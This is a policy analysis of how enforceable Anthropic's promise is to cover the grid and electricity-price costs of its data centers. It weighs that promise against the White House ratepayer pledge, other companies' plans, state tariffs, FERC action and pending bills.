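Texas law requires data centers to reduce their power use or disconnect when utilities ask them to during load shedding, according to NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*. In load shedding, the grid operator orders blackouts as a last resort to prevent a wider collapse. The law, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, applies to sites of 75 MW or more that connect after that year. Anthropic's Mitchell County site, at about 168 MW, meets the size threshold.

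This rule protects households from some blackouts but does little for their bills, because the grid can go years without shedding load. The Texas grid operator is finalizing separate rules that could do more. Sivaram reports that these rules would let data centers connect sooner if they agree to have their demand controlled.

PJM is moving toward compulsory cuts too. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report from July that PJM will cut off data centers and other large users during shortages. Federal regulators told regional grid operators in June to examine new ways of connecting large customers that can reduce their use. Geman reports that a Senate bill would explicitly allow states to make such reductions a condition of grid service.

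In June, utilities and data center companies were still looking for common operating guidelines for these cuts, experts told Trabish (2026) for *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* argues that planners also need load data they can trust, because without it they will keep building for a data center's full demand and the cuts will save little.

### Whether Anthropic has a reason to cut

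A 1 GW site that cuts 300 MW saves $28 million, which would pay for about 55 hours of idle chips at the Colossus rent. If the site has to make the full cut for more hours than that, Anthropic loses money. The actual break-even point is probably lower, because Anthropic hopes to earn more from its chips than it pays in rent. If it earns twice the rent, the break-even point falls to about 28 hours.

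Anthropic also has little spare computing capacity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the October prospectus that the company will need more capacity than it has already contracted. Many grid peaks come on summer weekdays in the late afternoon, when many people are still using Claude for work.

The incentive is different in Texas, which has no capacity market. Wholesale prices there can reach $5,000 per megawatt-hour in a shortage. A site that pays the wholesale price would save money by idling its chips whenever power cost more than about $1,700 per megawatt-hour. Texas also bases a transmission charge on use during four summer peaks, and Norris and colleagues say this charge can exceed 30% of a large customer's yearly bill. Avoiding it is profitable but shifts some grid costs to other customers.

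A faster grid connection is worth far more than any of these savings. Anthropic said in its November filing that access to power can limit its data center expansion, according to EconoTimes. At the Colossus price, a week of computing costs about $288 million, so opening a similar site one week earlier would be worth as much as ten years of the cuts in the example, at 55 hours a year.

That makes flexibility worth the cost for Anthropic, but the benefit would come at the start and the cost would continue for decades. Once the site was connected, the company would have a reason to resist each request to cut power. Paying a fine of less than about $1,700 per megawatt-hour would cost less than idling the chips. A contract like Georgia Power's, which lets the utility reduce delivery itself, is safer for other customers than one that relies on the data center to respond.

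### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has not published a curtailment contract, a test result or the number of megawatts it can cut. Its only known later step is joining the AI Energy Management Alliance, which Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI launched in September 2026. The group wants regulators to connect data centers to the grid faster if they can cut their demand. Sivaram said sites should qualify only if their cuts are "verifiable and enforceable" (Harder, 2026, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*). Anthropic could meet that standard at its own sites without waiting for new rules.

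The most useful evidence would be readings every 15 minutes from the meter where each data center connects to the grid. Anthropic could publish them for the grid's 100 highest-demand hours and for every emergency, along with the time and size of each request to cut power. Readings from the batteries and generators would show whether the site did less computing or switched to diesel. The record should also include requests that Anthropic refused and readings from the hours after each cut, when the site might use extra power to catch up.

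A data center that claims to have cut its power use has to show what it would otherwise have used. Suppose a site has a contract for 1,000 MW but is using only 700 MW on the day of a heat wave. It could claim a 300 MW cut without switching anything off. A simple safeguard is to set a limit in advance, such as 700 MW in any hour when the grid operator asks for help. The utility can then plan for 700 MW, and the meter shows whether the site stayed within the limit. To prove that it provided extra relief in an emergency, the site would also have to show that its use fell from the level just before the request.

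Frequent readings of power use might reveal when Anthropic is training a new model, which is a fair reason to delay publishing them by a few months. The utility and the grid operator should still see the readings immediately.

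## Who can enforce the promise

Anthropic published its promise on its own website, without a deadline, a penalty or a named recipient. Anyone who wants to enforce it has to find a separate legal duty to do the same thing. Such duties often exist for grid upgrades, but almost none exist for market prices.

### Contract, securities and consumer law

A household that sued Anthropic over a higher bill would probably lose. US courts generally enforce a promise only when the other side gave something for it, and households gave Anthropic nothing. Courts make an exception for people who reasonably relied on a promise and lost money as a result, but paying a utility bill doesn't count as reliance. A county that approved a site or granted a tax break because of the promise would have a better case, especially if its records showed that Anthropic raised the promise at a hearing. Even then, the court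 would compensate the county for its own loss, not residents for their bills.

The promise gained some legal weight in October 2026, when Anthropic repeated it in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Global Data Center Hub. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a misleading statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But they have to show that the statement was misleading at the time of the offering. If Anthropic intended in November 2026 to cover price increases but stopped paying in 2028, the statement was true when investors relied on it. Investors would have a much stronger case if they had an internal document from before the offering showing that the company had already decided not to pay.

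Investors would also have to show that the promise was important to them. The 1 GW data center in the earlier example cost other customers $365 million a year, which is less than half a percent of the roughly $81 billion Anthropic raised. A court might well consider that too small to matter. Damages would go to shareholders and depend on how far the share price fell, but avoiding a $365 million payment would, if anything, make the company worth more.

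Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh a stated public benefit against profit. Delaware lets only shareholders sue over that duty, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Ratepayers can't sue over it unless they are also large shareholders.

Consumer-protection law offers a slightly better way to enforce the promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads customers about something likely to affect their choices, and someone might subscribe to Claude partly because Anthropic says it protects ratepayers. For a first offense, though, the FTC usually orders the company to stop and can fine it only if it breaks the order. State attorneys general can often seek fines immediately, up to $10,000 per violation in Texas.

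There is a precedent for treating a company's public statements about its conduct as advertising. A California man sued Nike over what it had said about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's highest court allowed the case to proceed in 2002, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. But Nike had described existing conditions, while Anthropic has mostly described what it will do. A later claim by Anthropic that it had repaid households in Indiana would be much easier to test in court, which gives the company a legal reason to publish less about its payments.

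### How the promise compares with others

In January 2026, Microsoft's plan *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* said the company would ask utilities and state commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. The same month, OpenAI's *Stargate Community* promised that the company would pay its own way on energy, with a separate plan for each site. On 4 March, both companies signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, along with Amazon, Google, Meta, Oracle and xAI.

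| Subject | Anthropic, February | Microsoft, January | OpenAI, January | White House pledge, March | Firmest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Cover price increases its data centers cause | Avoid raising other customers' prices | Avoid raising local prices | Protect consumers from price hikes and lower their costs in the long term | Anthropic, because it promises to pay |
| Grid upgrades | 100% of upgrades needed to connect | Rates high enough to cover them | Pays its own way, site by site | All upgrades its data centers require, including network costs | Anthropic on the share, the pledge on network lines |
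| New power | "Work to" bring it online | Work with utilities to add it | Differs by site | "Build, bring, or buy" it and pay the full cost | Pledge |
| Market price effects | Estimate and cover them until new power is online | General promise only | General promise only | General promise only | Anthropic |
| Power it reserves but doesn't use | No commitment | Pays, since signing the March pledge | Pays, since signing the March pledge | Pays | Pledge |
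| Hours of shortage | Investing in systems to cut demand | Backup power where possible, under the March pledge | Backup power where possible, under the March pledge | Backup power "whenever possible" | None is firm |

Microsoft's method is easier to enforce because once a commission approves a higher rate, the utility can collect it even if Microsoft changes its mind. Anthropic also plans to pay for grid upgrades through its electricity charges, but it didn't say it would ask commissions to require those charges.

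Anthropic is the only one of the four with a specific commitment to pay for higher market prices. The pledge's general promise to prevent price hikes could cover them, since its list of commitments begins with "including by", which suggests the list is not exhaustive. But the pledge includes no method for estimating a price increase or returning money to customers. It relies mainly on new supply, which would cancel much of the increase if the plants opened on time. Unlike the companies that signed the pledge, Anthropic has promised to pay for the effect on prices while a data center waits for its plant.

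The pledge is clearly better than Anthropic's announcement on unused power. A company that has agreed to pay "whether they use the electricity or not" can't simply stop paying when it closes a data center, while the announcement doesn't address what happens after Anthropic leaves. But the pledge leaves the length of the commitment to negotiations with utilities and states, so a signatory could agree to a short contract and still comply.

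The pledge's wording on new power is firmer than Anthropic's but just as hard to apply. *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, points out that the pledge doesn't define what counts as new power. A contract with a plant already under construction might qualify, and so might restarting a closed nuclear plant. The firm also notes that the pledge doesn't address competition for natural gas and turbines.

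### Who has signed the White House pledge

Anthropic was not among the seven companies that signed in March. By late November, the list in the White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* had grown to more than 300 organizations, but Anthropic was still not on it. Anthropic and the administration have been in a dispute for much of the year. The Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and a senior official there reaffirmed its blacklisting in September (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). In October, Anthropic asked a full appeals court to reconsider a 2-1 ruling on the label (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The dispute may well explain why Anthropic didn't sign, but there is no public evidence that it does.

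Some of the companies that own or run Anthropic's data centers have signed, including Google, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon, which owns the New Carlisle campus. At the March signing, SpaceX's president said xAI would develop 1.2 GW of power as the main supply for its supercomputer, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*. If that happens, it could help people near Colossus, a site Anthropic's promise doesn't cover.

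Hut 8, TeraWulf, Cipher Mining and Fluidstack, whose sites Anthropic's promise most clearly covers, have not signed the pledge. The pledge does apply to much of the capacity that Anthropic's promise leaves out, so the two voluntary commitments together cover more data centers than either does alone. At Colossus and the shared cloud sites, however, nobody has specifically promised to repay higher market prices.

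Most of the names on the list were added on 23 July, when President Trump announced an expansion of the pledge. The Associated Press reported nearly 200 new signatories, while the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) puts the number at more than 200. MeriTalk breaks them down into 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers. The White House says the pledge now covers 80% of the power delivered to US homes and businesses. That figure is the share sold by utilities that have signed, not the share protected from price increases.

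Twenty-three governors, all Republicans, signed an addendum to the pledge, promising to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". Anthropic has sites in Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, whose governors signed, and in New York and Kentucky, whose governors did not. Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them, according to *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026). *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (States Newsroom, 2026) reported that Florida's Ron DeSantis was one of three Republican governors who declined. Two months earlier, he had signed a state law meant to stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses, so households in Florida may have more protection than those in some states whose governors signed the addendum.

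### Whether the pledge has any force

The president formalized the pledge in Proclamation 11014, which declares that it puts into effect "the national policy of the United States". The proclamation is worded more strongly than the pledge and says the companies "guarantee" their data centers won't raise household electricity costs. But it doesn't order any agency to check and sets no penalty. Perkins Coie concludes that the pledge can be enforced mainly through reputational and political pressure. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at the signing that the companies were making themselves accountable to the president and the American people.

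That gives the president some influence, because these companies want permits, federal contracts and friendly regulators, but it gives ratepayers none that they can use themselves. Trump once described the pledge as "PR help" (Boak, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*).

Critics have focused on the lack of penalties. Guillén reported that environmentalists and others regard the voluntary pledge as more of a photo opportunity. *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reports that energy market experts doubt the pledge would work even if companies kept it. PJM's independent monitor has expressed the same doubt about its region. *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes* (Boak, 2026) quotes Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a California consumer group, who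 complained that companies signing the pledge were "simultaneously opposing efforts at the state level" to make them deliver on it. This is probably the most damaging criticism, because a company that intends to keep a promise should have less reason to fight a law requiring the same thing.

Some of the pledge's supporters prefer it to be voluntary. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance said companies should be free to choose between adding power plants, paying for grid upgrades and negotiating rates. Different sites need different solutions, but the pledge asks for all three, so Londoño seems to be defending something looser than what the companies signed.

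The White House says the pledge is already producing results, including agreements in Indiana that will return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years. It also cites Entergy's agreement with Meta in Louisiana, under which Meta pays 100% of the costs to connect its data center. The pledge can't have caused that agreement, because Louisiana approved it in August 2025, seven months before the pledge was made. The 100% figure is also accurate only if "connect" excludes the work for which other customers are paying $470 million. Entergy will also supply Anthropic's Louisiana site, where an equally narrow reading of Anthropic's promise could leave other customers with part of the cost.

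Several utilities presented signing as confirmation of what they already did. Indiana Michigan Power, which serves New Carlisle, said in the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* that signing reaffirmed its existing approach. If so, signing changes little for its customers.

### The case for enforcement by the states

In *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, written for the Brookings Institution, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) take the pledge more seriously than most critics do. They argue that it contains the two most important protections: separate rates, which keep the cost of serving data centers out of other customers' bills, and payment for unused power, which protects those customers if a data center closes. Payment for unused power is especially important because, according to an estimate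 they cite, up to half of the large data center capacity announced for 2026 might never be built.

But they consider the pledge only a starting point, because states have the authority to set retail rates. They want legislatures to pass ratepayer protection laws and direct utility commissions to carry them out. A national association of regulators, or another independent body, could write a model tariff for commissions to adapt. They also mention a proposal by Travis Kavulla, a former Montana regulator, to replace the first-come, first-served queue for power with an "open season" that would allocate it by efficiency and cost. The essay discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are Brookings donors, though the essay's proposals would impose costs on all four.

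Commissions already have the power to set rates, so they can often act without new laws, as Klaus and MacCarthy accept. The chief executive of PPL, a utility company with customers in Pennsylvania and Kentucky, made a similar point in July when he described its "regulator-approved, enforceable tariffs". Under a tariff, unlike a pledge, the utility can bill the customer, keep the collateral if the customer doesn't pay and, in the end, cut off the power.

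Commissions don't always use their power well, though. In the proceedings that Martin and Peskoe reviewed, commissions often approved special contracts with little analysis. A law that requires a commission to publish the contract, or to reject it if other customers would pay more, leaves less room for a generous deal. It would also stay in force when new commissioners are appointed or elected.

State commissions also lack power over some important costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists says all customers in PJM pay for some data center connections because of a gap between state and federal regulation. Utilities recover the money through transmission rates that FERC approves, and state commissions generally have to let them pass those charges on. FERC doesn't usually review whether each local project was needed for one customer. The group wants regulators to assign these costs directly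 to the data centers. That would make Anthropic's promise on grid upgrades a normal condition of service, including for companies that made no such promise.

Skeptics, including *The Wall Street Journal*, doubted the pledge could be enforced because regulators, buyers and sellers of electricity set the price. The White House replied that the pledge now has commitments from all three groups. But its list includes no state utility commissions. In Louisiana and Georgia, whose governors signed, voters elect the commissioners, who don't answer to the governor.

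### What state rules require

Ohio and Virginia have gone furthest in making data centers pay. Ohio's large-load tariff requires the biggest sites to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. Virginia's commission created a separate rate class in November 2025 for customers that use 25 MW or more. These customers must sign contracts for at least 14 years, provide collateral, and pay at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60% of generation costs, even if they use less.

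Suppose a Virginia data center's contracted costs are $40 million a year for the wires and $160 million for generation. If it never switches on, it still owes $34 million and $96 million, or $130 million. Someone else has to cover the remaining $70 million unless the utility can sell the power or delay the plant. Kavulla has said Virginia may need to adjust the rule so that data centers' rates fully reflect their costs. A company that followed the White House pledge would pay the full $200 million.

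None of the sites publicly linked to Anthropic is in Ohio or Virginia. In Texas, where Anthropic has several, the legislature required data centers to pay the up-front costs of their grid connection but rejected a proposal for separate large-load tariffs. As of May, Louisiana had no standard tariff for very large customers. In Kentucky, the commission's order approving the Hawesville contract binds TeraWulf and the utilities but not Anthropic.

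In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul banned construction of large data centers for a year. The ban prevents new sites from raising bills during that time, but it doesn't repay anyone for increases caused by sites that are already running.

Pennsylvania is trying to use its tax system. In June Governor Josh Shapiro announced standards that would make data center developers pay the full cost of new generation built for them. He wants a law limiting the state's sales tax exemption for data centers to projects that meet the standards. The state expects the exemption to cost it more than $517 million a year by 2030–31, so losing it would be a heavy penalty. The state can withhold a tax break even where a commission has little authority over the price of power. It could also withhold the exemption from a company that refused to cover increases in market prices, but the standards don't require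 companies to cover them.

California ordered its commission to study whether data centers shift costs to other customers but did not enact protections. Georgia's legislature considered but did not pass a bill to stop utilities from charging other customers for data centers' costs. By late February 2026, legislators in 30 states had filed more than 300 bills on data centers, so the rules could be quite different in a year.

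### What FERC and Congress have done

FERC can do more about wholesale prices and regional power lines than any state. In June 2026 it ordered PJM and the other five regional grid operators under its authority to defend or revise their rules for connecting large customers, and gave them 60 days to answer. Its chair, Laura Swett, had said the commission would "push right up to [the] edge" of federal authority. FERC can reject an operator's rules and impose its own, and it can fine companies more than $1 million a day for breaking them.

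However, the order aims mainly to help data centers connect faster, not to protect ratepayers. It requires grid operators to respond but doesn't require Anthropic to pay anything. FERC could use the same process to require data centers to pay for the network upgrades they make necessary. That would make part of Anthropic's promise compulsory in regional markets outside Texas.

In January, the White House and the governors in PJM's region agreed on a more direct measure, which EPA (2026) describes as a plan for more than $15 billion of new power plants, with data centers paying for the plants built on their behalf whether they use them or not. In July, a White House spokeswoman accused PJM of failing to carry it out. PJM has since filed a plan with FERC for a special auction to buy new capacity. If FERC approves the auction and a binding rule makes data centers pay for the new supply, Anthropic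 would have less to repay, though customers would still pay the prices set in auctions that PJM has already held.

The bill in Congress closest to the White House pledge is the Ratepayer Protection Act, sponsored by Republican Gabe Evans and Democrat Kathy Castor. A House committee approved it 52–0 in July. The Associated Press wrote that it would require data centers to pay for grid upgrades, but States Newsroom reported that it would only require state regulators to consider adopting standards that do so. States Newsroom is more likely to be right, because states control retail rates and Congress has often required them only to consider rate standards. In that case, a state commission could hold a hearing, reject the standards and still comply with the law.

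The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, supported an earlier version of the bill that covered all very large electricity users. It objected when the committee narrowed the bill to data centers, arguing that growth in other industries can also raise electricity bills. The objection is reasonable, since a new aluminum smelter running around the clock would tighten the market in much the same way.

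Senator Adam Schiff's bill would give large customers a stronger incentive, because they would get priority for a grid connection only if they met conditions similar to the pledge's. An earlier connection is worth more to Anthropic than avoiding most fines. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced another bill to protect ratepayers on 11 February, the day Anthropic made its promise. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December, and any that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

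### The Texas governor's guidelines

In August 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic agreed to follow guidelines from Texas Governor Greg Abbott that require data center operators to pay for their own electric infrastructure and reuse their own water. This agreement overlaps with Anthropic's earlier promise to pay for grid upgrades, and it is the only later commitment on electricity costs that Anthropic is known to have made to a public official. In July, when Abbott called for a ban on data centers in rural neighborhoods, he also said data centers should reduce the cost of electricity for Texans. Anthropic has promised only to cover the increases it causes, so a rule requiring lower costs would go further.

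Abbott's guidelines are not a law, but Texas has some power over companies that ignore them. His pause on air permits showed that a governor can hold up a gas plant, and the delay could cost Anthropic far more than paying for a substation. But the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, doesn't have to adopt the guidelines, and the state loses much of its leverage once a plant has its permit and is running.

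### Which parts are compulsory

The table shows what each rule requires of a data center like Anthropic's. If a landlord signs the electricity contract, the landlord must meet these requirements.

| Rule | Status | What it makes compulsory | What stays voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-load tariffs in Ohio and Virginia | In force | Minimum payments for reserved capacity, with collateral | Repaying market price effects, cutting demand at the peak |
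| Texas law on large loads | In force | Up-front connection costs, cuts when the grid operator orders blackouts | New power, market price effects, cuts at ordinary peaks |
| Pennsylvania's standards | Announced in June, with a law proposed to back them | If enacted, the cost of new generation for projects that want the tax exemption | Market price effects |
| FERC's order on large loads | Issued in June | An answer from grid operators | All four of Anthropic's commitments, until new rules take effect |
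| Ratepayer Protection Act | Approved by a House committee in July | If enacted, states have to consider standards | All four, unless a state adopts the standards |
| Texas governor's guidelines | Accepted by Anthropic in August | Nothing by law, though the state controls permits | Market price effects, new power |
| White House pledge | Not signed by Anthropic | Nothing | All of it |

Rules already cover much of the cost of grid connections, so in some states Anthropic's first commitment mainly covers what a tariff leaves out. Rules on adding new power and cutting demand at peak times are developing quickly. But no rule in the table would require Anthropic to repay households for higher market prices. A state that tried to require this could protect only its own residents, and a data center's owner would probably argue that the state was interfering with wholesale prices, which FERC regulates.

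Anthropic could make the promise binding by adding a clause to its electric service contract, or having its landlord add one to theirs. The clause would name an independent analyst, set a formula for Anthropic's share of any price increase and require a yearly credit through the utility. With a commission's approval, the utility could collect the money like any other charge. Perkins Coie expects regulators to use the White House pledge as a benchmark even for companies that haven't signed it, so Anthropic may have to discuss its terms with them anyway. The Hawesville site would be a practical place to start, because the Kentucky commission already has to approve any change to the site's electric service contract.
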